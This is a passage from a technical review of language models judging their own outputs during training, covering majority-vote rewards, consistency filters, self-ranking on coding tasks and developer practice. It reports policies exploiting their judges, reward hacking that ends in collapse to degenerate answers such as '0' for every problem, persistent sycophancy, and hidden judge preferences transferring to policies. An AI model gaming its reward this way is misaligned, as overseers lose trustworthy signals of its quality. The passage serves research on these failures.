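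The measured rate of accepting the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5% after training, but each version of the model scored its own replies, so the increase could have come from a change in the scorer. To check, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had the frozen 31B model score both sets of replies. Its scores gave much higher rates, 54.3% before training and 58.6% after, but also showed an increase. The direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than either pair of figures.

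Training made the model more consistent when giving moral verdicts but less consistent when comparing arguments. After training, swapping the order of two human-written arguments changed its verdict for 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%, and it declared more ties. On the pairs it could resolve both before and after training, accuracy hardly changed (82.4% before and 82.2% after). If the model also became less consistent when judging its own arguments, more comparisons in each tournament would have ended in ties, leaving the policy with less to learn from.

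The arguments also grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty. The penalty depends on how far an argument's length is from its group's average, so it doesn't discourage the whole group from growing longer. If all eight arguments grow by 300 words, their penalties stay the same. Responses also grew longer in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, but that method had no length penalty.

### Did the policy fool its judge?

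The policy may have learned to sound convincing to its judge without arguing any better. Or it may have learned to argue better, and the mistake was assuming that good arguments lead to good moral judgment. The study can't show which happened because no person rated the policy's arguments.

The test on human-written arguments also poorly predicted what the judge would reward. In that test, the judge's overall verdict agreed most often with its verdict on rhetoric, which suggested that it might favour persuasive style. On the policy's own arguments, the overall verdict agreed least with the verdict on rhetoric and most with the verdict on whether an argument helped to resolve the issue, although the judge still slightly favoured simpler sentence structure.

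De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a policy trained to reach verdicts takes its premises from the user's own account because that is the easiest source. They haven't tested this directly, but putting four carefully chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt had a similar effect. Verdict changes fell to 2.1%, lower than after training, while acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%. The examples also reduced sycophancy to 26.8%, which training never did.

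The result doesn't depend on taking the dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels, or on leaving the model's private reasoning out of the training. One further training run used invented dilemmas, and another let the reward shape the private reasoning as well as the visible answer. Both produced about the same gain in consistency as the main run, and both resulting policies were more sycophantic than the main run's.

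The decisive style might not depend on self-judgment either, since any judge of argument quality might have produced it. The researchers never trained a policy against a fixed judge, such as the 31B model, for comparison. They also used only one size of policy and ran each version of the training once. The study is good evidence that a judge's approval and better judgment can diverge, but not that sharing weights made this worse.

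### When the most common answer becomes the reward

With moral arguments, it is hard to say when a policy starts getting worse. It is easier in mathematics, where researchers can check the reward against a withheld answer key. They have done this for majority-vote rewards, where the policy attempts a problem several times and each attempt earns 1 if it reaches the most common final answer and 0 otherwise. This reward comes entirely from the policy, although it isn't a preference judgment, because no one asks the model which answer is better.

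He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this does to a single problem. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. If the policy adjusts fully to the reward, under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the new probability is

p′ = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). With β at 1, the odds grow by a factor of e, or 2.72, at each update. Suppose the policy gives a certain wrong answer half the time and the right answer 30% of the time:

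| Answer | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer (wrong) | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Right answer | 30% | 16% | 7% |
| All others | 20% | 11% | 5% |

A real training step moves only part of the way, so the table shows the fastest possible change. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 100% if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more common. If the answer at 50% had been correct, the same updates would have made the policy almost always right.

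This is why accuracy can improve at first. If, on six problems out of ten, the right answer has a probability of 50% and wins the vote, and on the other four it has a probability of 30% and loses, average accuracy starts at 42% and approaches 60%. All of the gain comes from problems where the majority was already right. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the share of problems with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so voting is least reliable where the policy most needs to improve.

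### Why accuracy rises and then collapses

By this arithmetic, accuracy in the example should level off at 60%, but in longer experiments accuracy usually falls. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues reported early gains from majority voting, followed by reward hacking and collapse.

He et al. studied the pattern more systematically. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority voting matched or beat rewards from the answer key on three sets of competition problems. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried many settings for the batch size, the number of attempts, the sampling temperature and the KL penalty, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the problems.

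Rewards based on the model's confidence failed in other ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, which favours short answers, the policy's answers became too brief. Rewards that favoured low average uncertainty about the next token led the policy to fill its answers with repetition, which is easy to predict.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results from majority voting, which helped only a Qwen model with extra pretraining on mathematics. A general-purpose Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.

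A model can earn a perfect score under majority voting by giving the same answer to everything. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. All its attempts agree, so they all earn the full reward. The example is hypothetical, but the science model that Rahman and colleagues trained was heading towards the same kind of state.

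Hard problems could lead a policy to give the same default answer every time. Suppose eight attempts at a problem give "0" twice and six other answers once each. "0" wins the vote with only a quarter of the attempts. If "0" wins on many hard problems, each of them pushes the policy towards answering "0". Once all the attempts agree, GRPO can't reverse this, because identical rewards provide no training signal.

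Whether the policy collapses also depends on the size of the training set. When He and colleagues trained on 32 or 128 problems, the policy didn't collapse within 600 steps, but it did with 512 or more. They suggest that a policy can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much else. That makes majority voting safer for brief training on a small set of problems that a developer wants solved. Liao and colleagues trained on the unlabelled test problems themselves, and majority voting raised Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's accuracy on a set of 500 from 43.9% to 61.6%. Rahman and colleagues had found no benefit for Llama models when they trained on one set of problems and tested on others.

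In tests of seven models by He et al., those that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from ordinary training with an answer key. The tests used settings chosen to speed up the collapse, which came after 14 to 195 steps. A developer could therefore choose a model for a longer run by first comparing how long the candidates last under these settings.

Asking the model to check its answers worked better than rewarding its confidence. In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen3 models judged their own solutions to Countdown puzzles. The reward became less accurate at around step 200, apparently because the policy had begun to exploit the judge, but its accuracy then recovered, and the policy's true success rate rose throughout. So exploitation of a self-judge doesn't always lead to collapse, at least when answers are easy to check. The smallest pretrained model succeeded with only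 one of two judging prompts, while an instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. Simonds and colleagues also found that success on Countdown depended on the judging prompt.

### Can wrong votes still teach the right lesson?

He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained it only on those. The model became more confident in its wrong answers, yet its accuracy on other problems improved. This result is hard to explain by looking at each problem separately.

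Wilson, Huang and Huang (October 2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A training step adds up the weight changes from all the problems in a batch and applies the total to the shared weights. The paper estimates that, in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's answer to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the answer to its own problem. The effect of wrong labels depends mainly on whether those in a batch push the weights in the same direction.

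Suppose 64 problems in a batch of 256 have wrong labels, and each error pushes the weights one unit off course. If the errors push in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and add up to about 8 units, the square root of 64. If they all push in the same direction, they add up to 64. The push that the correct labels share also grows in proportion to the batch size, so a large enough batch makes unrelated errors small by comparison, but not shared ones.

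To test this, Wilson and colleagues took answers from five models and calculated the training update twice, once with majority voting and once with the answer key. They measured alignment by the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. After they corrected for the random choice of problems, the cosine was close to 1 for all five models.

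They then damaged the answer key on purpose. One method reversed labels at random. Another reversed the same share of labels by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Source of the reward | Answers labelled wrongly | Alignment with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random reversals | 20.4% | 1.011 |
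| Reversals by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Reversals by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Trained reward model | – | 0.982 |

(The estimate can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.) Random label reversals weaken the update without changing its average direction. If 30% of labels are reversed, they cancel an equal number of correct labels, which leaves 40% of the original push on average. If a similar number of errors had followed a rule about length, training would have pushed the policy slightly away from correct answers.

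In the last row, the trained reward model's update was slightly less well aligned than the update from the policy's own vote, because the reward model's errors favoured the same kinds of answer on every problem. This was measured with one reward model and one policy before training began, but it shows that an external reward model can make more harmful errors than the policy's own vote, even though its weights are separate.

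Wilson and colleagues compared majority voting with an answer key as the reward, training Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each. They then gave the model 64 attempts at every problem in a held-out test. Its most common answer was right on 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after training with majority voting and 84.5% after training with the answer key. The accuracy of a single attempt rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with majority voting and 26.2 with the answer key. Majority voting mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably, while the answer key also changed more of its usual answers from wrong to right.

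Wilson and colleagues' analysis also stops before the stage where policies collapse. Over the nine steps they examined in detail, errors from successive steps built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Twenty steps is also very short compared with the 1,000 steps of He and colleagues' most stable run. The explanation therefore accounts for the early gains better than for the later decline, though it does suggest what might cause the decline. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to add up when many problems involve the same misconception, or when training returns repeatedly to the same problems. A default answer such as "0" would be an extreme case, since every hard problem would push the model toward the same answer.

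On this account, a judge of open-ended answers is more vulnerable to exploitation than a majority vote. A wrong vote in mathematics usually affects one problem, while a judge's preference for long, confident or familiar-sounding answers affects every prompt. In the DeepMind study, 86% of style features changed in the same direction under all five ethical frameworks, which shows how uniform such an effect can be. Larger batches and more varied dilemmas wouldn't cancel a preference like that. Detecting it with Wilson and colleagues' method would require trusted labels for the policy's own answers, and no answer key can supply those for moral arguments.

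## Which outside checks do working systems keep?

A developer without trusted labels can compare a model's judgments with each other. If the model picks a different winner when asked in a different way, at least one of its judgments is unreliable. This check takes only computation, but it adds no information beyond what the model's weights already contain. Running a program's tests or paying a person for a label takes more resources but brings in new evidence. Developers of large models use self-judgment alongside such outside evidence.

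### Keeping the verdicts that agree

A policy trained with DPO can rank two answers in two ways. It can act as a judge and name the better one, or a program can compare the implicit rewards that DPO gives them. Zhou, Guo and colleagues compared the two rankings while training Mistral 7B by ordinary self-rewarding (*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, 2025). The rankings conflicted on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The judge was apparently the weaker of the two, with only about 50% accuracy on the original RewardBench.

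Zhou and colleagues then trained the model so that its two methods of comparing answers would agree. At each step, each method gives a probability that one answer is better. If either probability is above 70%, an extra loss term pulls the other towards it. DPO trains only on pairs where both methods pick the same winner. To make the judge more consistent, they average its verdicts over two wordings of the prompt, each with the answers in both orders.

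The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for four sources of preferences. The external reward model is an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

| Source of preferences | Win rate before | Win rate after three rounds | Final answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's grades | 10.7% | 10.7% | 1,192 |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 14.2% | 1,390 |
| External reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% | 1,291 |
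| Judge and implicit reward in agreement | 10.8% | 24.9% | 1,941 |

The agreement method did much better than the external reward model, but the methods differed in more than the source of the preferences. The agreement method relabels pairs at every training step and corrects for length, while the other methods label each round's pairs once. It is also unclear how much filtering for agreement contributed. When Zhou and colleagues left out DPO on the agreeing pairs in the last round, the win rate still reached 22.4%, because pulling the implicit reward towards the judge's verdict also trains the policy. They didn't test keeping DPO without the filter.

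A GPT-4 model graded these answers. Accuracy stayed at about 36.5% on school mathematics problems, which have an answer key, though the training prompts had little to do with mathematics.

Their second experiment, which started from a version of Mistral 7B already tuned to follow instructions, shows that win rates can mislead when they aren't corrected for answer length. Ordinary self-rewarding raised the raw win rate from 16.1% to 28.4%, but answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters, and the length-controlled win rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%. With the agreement method, the length-controlled rate rose from 22.1% to 35.0%.

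A model can also be compared with its own past. CREAM (2024), as Zhou and colleagues summarise it, uses regularisation to keep a model's DPO rewards consistent from one round to the next. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, use past verdicts to train a generative reward model. For each pair of answers, the model writes eight evaluations, each ending in a verdict. If a verdict for answer A counts as +1 and a verdict for B as −1, the pair's label is the sign of

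average of the current verdicts + average of the pair's earlier labels

Suppose each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1. If five of the eight current verdicts favour B, their average is −0.25. If three of the pair's four earlier labels favoured A, their average is +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the label is A. Evaluations that chose A get a reward of 1, and the others get −1. If the sum is zero, no evaluation gets a reward. Evaluations that match the label get another 0.1 if their text is among the most similar to the rest.

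The scores below are averages over five benchmarks for judges.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Majority vote of current verdicts | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM without the 0.1 bonus | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| ConsistRM | 71.0 | 73.5 |

Across four starting models, training with ConsistRM beat training on human labels by 1.0 to 1.6 points. But ConsistRM also included a bonus for similar evaluations, which the version trained on human labels lacked. Without that bonus, the 8B ConsistRM model scored slightly below the human-label version. So the result doesn't show that the model's own labels were better than human ones.

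Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human annotation, but they used human labels to choose the training pairs. They removed every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label, so a developer without labels couldn't have built the same set. This left about 12,000 to 13,000 pairs for these two models. They tested the resulting models only as judges and didn't use them to train a policy.

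### Why agreement misses a stable error

Checking whether two verdicts agree is a good way to filter out errors that vary from one verdict to the next. If each verdict is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs, and 84% of those labels are right.

Filtering for agreement works much less well when both verdicts share the same bias. Suppose that on 20% of pairs the model always picks the worse answer because it is longer, however the developer asks. On the other 80%, each verdict is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. The filter keeps every pair affected by the length error but only 68% of the rest. Accuracy rises from 64% to 69%, but the length error now affects 27% of the training pairs instead of 20% and accounts for 86% of the remaining mistakes. Errors that push training in one direction do more damage than scattered ones, as Wilson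 and colleagues found for majority voting, so the filtered data could train a worse policy despite its higher accuracy.

ConsistRM's rule also makes early mistakes hard to reverse. If all of a pair's earlier labels favour A, their average is +1, and even eight current verdicts for B only bring the sum to zero. The pair then gets no reward on that pass, and B can become the label only on a later pass.

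The remaining errors did little harm in that experiment. The labels' agreement with human labels rose from 80% to 91.5% during training. When Liang and colleagues removed the pairs with wrong labels and retrained the 8B model, its average score hardly changed, from 73.5 to 73.3. They attribute this to how few wrong labels remained. A larger group of errors with a common cause might have mattered more.

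Training for consistency can also improve only the consistency measure. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, the policy's moral verdicts became more consistent, but it stayed just as sycophantic. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, the model became biased towards high grades when it checked its own judgments.

### Letting tests decide before the judge does

Running a program can expose an error that the model makes every time. When an agent tries to fix a bug in a code repository, the reward can be 1 if the fix passes the tests and 0 if it fails, regardless of how the model judges the fix.

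Tests don't measure how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. If all eight attempts at a task fail, they receive the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them, even if one attempt found the faulty function and another never opened the right file. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore had the policy rank its own failed attempts.

The judge is the live policy. It is given the bug report, the actions and results of two failed attempts, and a reference patch that fixes the bug, but not the private reasoning behind either attempt. It picks the attempt that made more useful progress and marks its preference as slight, clear or strong. A Bradley-Terry model turns these comparisons into scores, giving stronger preferences more weight. Failed attempts with scores near the average get no reward adjustment, and the others get one between −0.15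 and +0.15. A successful attempt always gets a reward of 1, so it outranks any failed one.

The judge can still do harm even though its adjustment is limited. When every attempt fails, the training signal comes entirely from the judge's ranking. Even when one of eight attempts passes, the best failure can earn 0.15 while the other seven attempts average 0.12, so training slightly reinforces a failed attempt. Wu and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other attempts without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps these effects small. GRPO does divide by it, which would magnify the effects when every attempt fails.

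The researchers tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

| Policy | Tests only | Tests and self-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 training steps | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 training steps | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 training steps | 34.4% | 35.5% |

These scores also come from tests, so the gains can't come from a grader's preferences. Random adjustments of the same size gave the 14B model 30.9%, so the judge's rankings contained useful information. Scores also rose in all six comparisons on two other agent benchmarks. But the gains are small. The 32B model gained 1.1 points, less than the 1.7-point standard deviation of its baseline score. The margins of error also come from repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs.

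The policy didn't have to be a very good judge. Every ten training steps, the researchers had Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI, judge 200 of the pairs the policy had judged. The two models' agreement, measured by macro-F1, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 and fell somewhat late in training. Guessing between two equally common options would give about 0.5. Kimi K2.5 can be wrong, so these figures don't measure the policy's accuracy directly.

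Access to the reference patch probably helped the judge a great deal, since the patch showed which file the fix had to change. Wu and colleagues varied the reward formula and which attempts were ranked, but not access to the patch, so the study doesn't show how well the policy could rank its failures without it. Ranking successful attempts as well as failures brought no further gain (33.1%, compared with 33.2% for ranking only failures). The extra judging lengthened training by about 20%.

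### Which labels are worth buying?

Developers can often buy labels. They could pay for the correct answers to some mathematics problems and let the policy's majority vote label the rest. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied which answers to buy.

Researchers confirmed that wrong votes cause the collapse seen in majority-vote training. The accuracy of the votes fell before the policy's performance dropped sharply. When the researchers used an answer key to leave out problems where the majority vote was wrong, training stayed stable.

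Wrong votes differ in how much they mislead, though. An attempt's advantage is its reward after GRPO's adjustment for the group. Wang and colleagues measure the value of a label by how much it would change these advantages:

value = ‖advantages from the correct answer − advantages from the vote‖

The bars stand for the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. If five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, the vote assigns those five an advantage of +0.77 and the other three −1.29.

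- If the other three are all correct, the true answer reverses every sign, and the distance is 5.7.
- If none of the eight is correct, the true answer gives every attempt the same reward and therefore no advantage. The distance is 2.8. Buying the label stops the policy from learning the wrong answer, but there is no correct attempt to reinforce.
- If the majority had been correct, the distance would be zero and the label would be wasted.

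The most valuable labels are therefore for problems where the policy sometimes finds the right answer but usually gives another one.

A developer can't calculate this value before buying the label, so the paper's method, CARE, predicts it. CARE trains two small classifiers on the model's internal states, the lengths of its answers and how the answers are divided. The first predicts whether the vote is right. CARE uses the vote as the label for the problems where it seems most reliable, and gives a label less weight when the classifier is less sure. The second classifier picks the most valuable labels to buy from the remaining problems, and CARE drops the rest. In its best setting for the 4B model, CARE used votes for 25% of the problems, bought answers for 20% and dropped the other 55%. Each purchase also gives the classifiers new training data.

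The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Labels used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% bought at random, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% bought where votes were most divided, votes for the rest | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% bought using CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
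| All problems labelled | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

With a fifth of the labels, CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between majority voting and full labelling. Labelling the same number of problems at random barely helped, and most of the other methods still collapsed. Labelling the problems with the most divided votes was little better, presumably because it misses confidently wrong answers.

Dropping doubtful problems also helped. Wang and colleagues tried choosing labels by their true value, which requires knowing all the answers in advance, and kept the votes for the remaining problems. The 8B model reached only 39.5%, compared with 43.6% under CARE. With the simpler ways of choosing labels, training on the chosen labels alone worked better than adding the votes.

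CARE remained stable for two passes through about 17,000 problems, while majority voting collapsed in the same period. This is encouraging, but the most stable majority-vote run in He and colleagues' experiments lasted about four passes before collapsing. A longer run would show whether CARE prevents the collapse or only delays it.

The same approach might work for preferences. A developer could pay people to compare the pairs on which the policy's judgment is most likely to mislead training. This would be harder than in mathematics, where one purchased answer is enough to check all eight attempts. A human comparison ranks only two answers and may be wrong. CARE also relies on a vote over short final answers, which wouldn't work for essays.

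### What large developers report

The Chinese company DeepSeek combined several sources of reward to train DeepSeek-V3, its 671-billion-parameter model (DeepSeek, 2024). It used rules and test cases wherever they could check an answer, because they are hard for a policy to exploit. For other questions, it trained a reward model from an early version of DeepSeek-V3, using preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward. It also used DeepSeek-V3's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions, guided by written principles as in Constitutional AI.

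DeepSeek-V3 was a good judge for its time. It scored 87.0% on the original RewardBench with one verdict and 89.6% with a majority vote of six, while the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the comparison scored 86.7% and 88.7% with one verdict. Voting raised DeepSeek-V3's score on reasoning from 84.3% to 89.2%, but its score on ordinary chat stayed at 96.9%. Voting should have this effect if the model makes the same chat errors each time and many of its reasoning errors are random.

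DeepSeek states that the self-feedback significantly improved the model in subjective evaluations, but gives no results for a version trained without it. It did publish such a comparison for the use of data from its reasoning model. DeepSeek also doesn't explain how it divided open-ended questions between the model's votes and the trained reward model, since it assigns creative writing to the reward model too. DeepSeek-V3 therefore shows that a developer found self-judgment useful enough to include, but not that it could replace the reward model.

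Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes a closer connection between self-judgment and mechanical checks. The model uses rubrics to compare pairs of its own answers to open-ended prompts, and the results become the reward. Moonshot also keeps updating the model as a critic, using its attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards. These updates can correct a judge that prefers a failed solution, which agreement alone could not do. Moonshot hopes that better judgment on checkable tasks will carry over to open-ended ones. That is plausible for skills such as following an argument, but a critic can't learn from mathematics problems how much detail a worried patient wants. Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous.

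DeepSeek (2026) went further with DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. It kept rules and tests for tasks that are easy to check, but dropped conventional reward models, which output only a score. For harder tasks, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model and uses rubrics to evaluate answers. The policy is a live judge, because reinforcement learning trains its judging along with its writing.

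This arrangement applies to the specialist models that DeepSeek trains first, for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. A single final model is then trained to match the probabilities of more than ten of these specialists on its own text. Because this stage doesn't train the final model to raise a judge's score, the model has less opportunity to learn new ways of exploiting a judge. It can still copy any bad behavior that the specialists learned from their judges.

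| Model | What the model judges | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open-ended questions, alongside a trained reward model | Written principles, rules and test cases, and checks of the non-reasoning examples used for supervised fine-tuning |
| Kimi K2 | Open-ended answers | Rubrics, preference data to start the critic, and tasks with checkable results |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Tasks that are hard to verify | A small, diverse set of annotations, and rules and tests for other tasks |

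DeepSeek claims that the V4 arrangement gives "highly robust scoring" and better performance with few human annotations. Its description of the method doesn't give the number of annotations, the judge's agreement with people or a comparison with a conventional reward model. The finished model's benchmark results can't isolate the effect of the judging method, because DeepSeek also changed the architecture, the optimiser and the way it combines specialists. A direct test would train the same specialist twice from the same annotations, once with the policy as the judge and once with a separate reward model, and have people compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Repeating the comparison at several points during training would also show whether the policy's scores continued to match human preferences as it changed.

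## What if the judging model's own values are wrong?

When a policy's scores stop matching human preferences, the judge may have made a mistake, or it may have applied a standard that people don't share. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a business plan that will lose money, and one answer points out the problem while the other praises the plan. A judge that rewards honest advice but can't follow the accounts may choose the praise by mistake. A second judge may notice the losses and still choose the praise, because it ranks encouragement above honesty. Better reasoning would correct the first judge's mistake, but it would only make the second judge better at finding convincing praise.

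Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, makes a similar distinction. It attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values into good actions. Benchmarks for judges don't separate these causes. A judge with wrong values loses points only where the labels conflict with those values, so it could score perfectly on mathematics.

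### The argument from missing correction

The worry about self-judgment is that training would leave a wrong standard in place:

1. A model that judges its own answers rewards what it already favours.
2. If what it favours is flawed, the flaw affects its verdicts as well as its writing.
3. Nothing else in the reward counts against the flaw.

If all three claims are true, we have no reason to expect training to remove the flaw. Whether training makes it worse depends on the judge's scores. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are flattering and the judge adds 0.2 to each one's score. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, full optimisation multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, which raises its share from 10% to 45%. If the judge ignores flattery, the share stays at 10%, unless flattery is linked to something else the judge rewards. If the judge subtracts 0.2, the share falls to 1.5%.

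*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* warns that, in the worst case, each round of training reinforces the judge's bias and makes it harder to find, but it argues this without measuring it. The DeepMind experiment on moral arguments had a milder result, in which the policy's sycophancy merely persisted.

### Does the judge share the writer's flaws?

A model can break a rule when it writes and notice the breach when it judges. Constitutional AI depends on this when a model criticises its own harmful answers. *SpecEval* (2025) gives more direct evidence from models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which judged their own answers against their makers' published guidelines. The adherence scores were 0.816, 0.759 and 0.64, so the models found many faults in their own answers. Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies gave similar scores,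 which suggests that the models weren't especially lenient towards themselves, though this comparison can't reveal faults that all three judges miss.

The second claim is more plausible for preferences that no guideline mentions. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, looked for one such preference with a word-association task. They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and asked it to put one of them after each word in a list of good and bad words. The table shows how often GPT-4o's choices favoured GPT.

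| What GPT-4o was told about its identity | GPT over Claude | GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Public website, with OpenAI's own instructions | 90% | 98% |
| Developer interface, nothing | 51% | 53% |
| Developer interface, that it was ChatGPT | 91% | 94% |
| Developer interface, that it was the rival | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The preference therefore followed the identity in the prompt, even when that identity was false. The same preference extended to the models' makers. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google 98% of the time when told it was ChatGPT, and 10% of the time when told it was a rival. The effect was less uniform for chief executives, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference didn't always fully reverse.

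The identity a model was assigned also affected its ratings. GPT-4o rated the safety of a hospital chatbot on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave a GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 4.57 and 5.12. Across similar ratings of job candidates and software, the two models tested favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 65.6% of responses. Telling the models to be neutral barely changed that. Lehr and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were not role-playing, although a model playing a partisan character could also ignore the instruction.

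Like other self-preference, this bias should mostly cancel out when one policy writes both answers, but it could matter when the answers discuss the model or its maker. If a user asks which company's chatbot a hospital should buy, the judge might reward the answer that promotes its own maker's. Lehr and colleagues didn't train a policy on such judgments, so this risk hasn't been demonstrated. Leaving the model's name out of the judging prompt could reduce the bias but probably wouldn't remove it, since both models also paired words like "me" with good words when the prompt gave them no identity.

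### Can a judge pass on a preference that no answer mentions?

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that models can acquire preferences from seemingly unrelated data. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), they prompted a "teacher" model to have a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write material that didn't mention the trait, such as sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers developed the same preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also cites later work in which the trait disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, differed between training and testing.

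The original experiments found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find some, using small models trained on number sequences. When teacher and student were copies of one model, 97% of training runs produced a student with a stronger preference than any untreated control, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. A shared origin isn't necessary for transfer, but it makes transfer much stronger.

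Although a self-judge shares its origin with the policy, the subliminal learning experiments don't show that self-selection creates new values. The teacher in those experiments started with a trait the student lacked, and a policy that trains on answers chosen by an identical copy has no such trait to absorb. The judge's prompt is a concern, however, because the policy usually doesn't see it when writing answers, and it can be enough to give the judge a different preference.

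In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge can pass on a bias through its choices alone, using two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The policy wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and the judge, which had been told that it loved an animal such as cats, only chose a winner and a loser. The winner was the sequence whose probability rose most when the cat-loving prompt replaced the judge's ordinary one. DPO on these pairs moved the policy's stated preference towards cats, and training on the reversed pairs moved it away. A second round sometimes strengthened the effect, though results varied between animals. Comparing the judge's scores under the two prompts also isolates the hidden preference more cleanly than normal judging would.

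*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) therefore used the judge's full score with GRPO. The policies, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was the same model as the policy, but prompted or fine-tuned to favor one animal, and its score was the log-probability it assigned to the list. The paper compared each policy with a twin whose judge favored a different animal. The policy picked up the judge's hidden preference in 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, material and animals.

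They explain the transfer with an approximation for a single training step:

difference in preference ∝ sum over answers of d × k

Here d is how much more one judge favours an answer than the other, and k is how much making that answer more probable shifts the policy's preference between the two animals. Suppose four answers have k values of 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. If d is +1 for the first two and −1 for the others, the sum of d × k is 0.6 and the preference moves. If d is +1, −1, −1 and +1, the sum is zero and the preference does not move, although the judges disagree just as much.

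This is why the judge's origin matters. Judges from another model family and judges with 8 billion parameters also showed the hidden preference in their scores. But they favoured different answers, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer. With invented words, the preference passed partly through spelling, because judges favoured words containing letters from their animal's name.

The effects were small, typically a difference of about 7% between the twins in the relative probability of the two animals' names. Kim and Choi also tried judges told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. Six of twelve combinations showed an effect at the end of training, but in two of those six the policy moved away from the judge's trait. The judge told to love being harsh made Qwen more likely to describe itself as harsh, but any shift these judges caused in the policy's implied choices was at most one percentage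 point.

Researchers have observed hidden preferences passing from a judge to a policy built on the same model. But they planted those preferences in small models and used log-probabilities instead of written verdicts. It is still an open question whether a value that arises on its own in a large model would spread the same way.

### Can written principles supply the standard?

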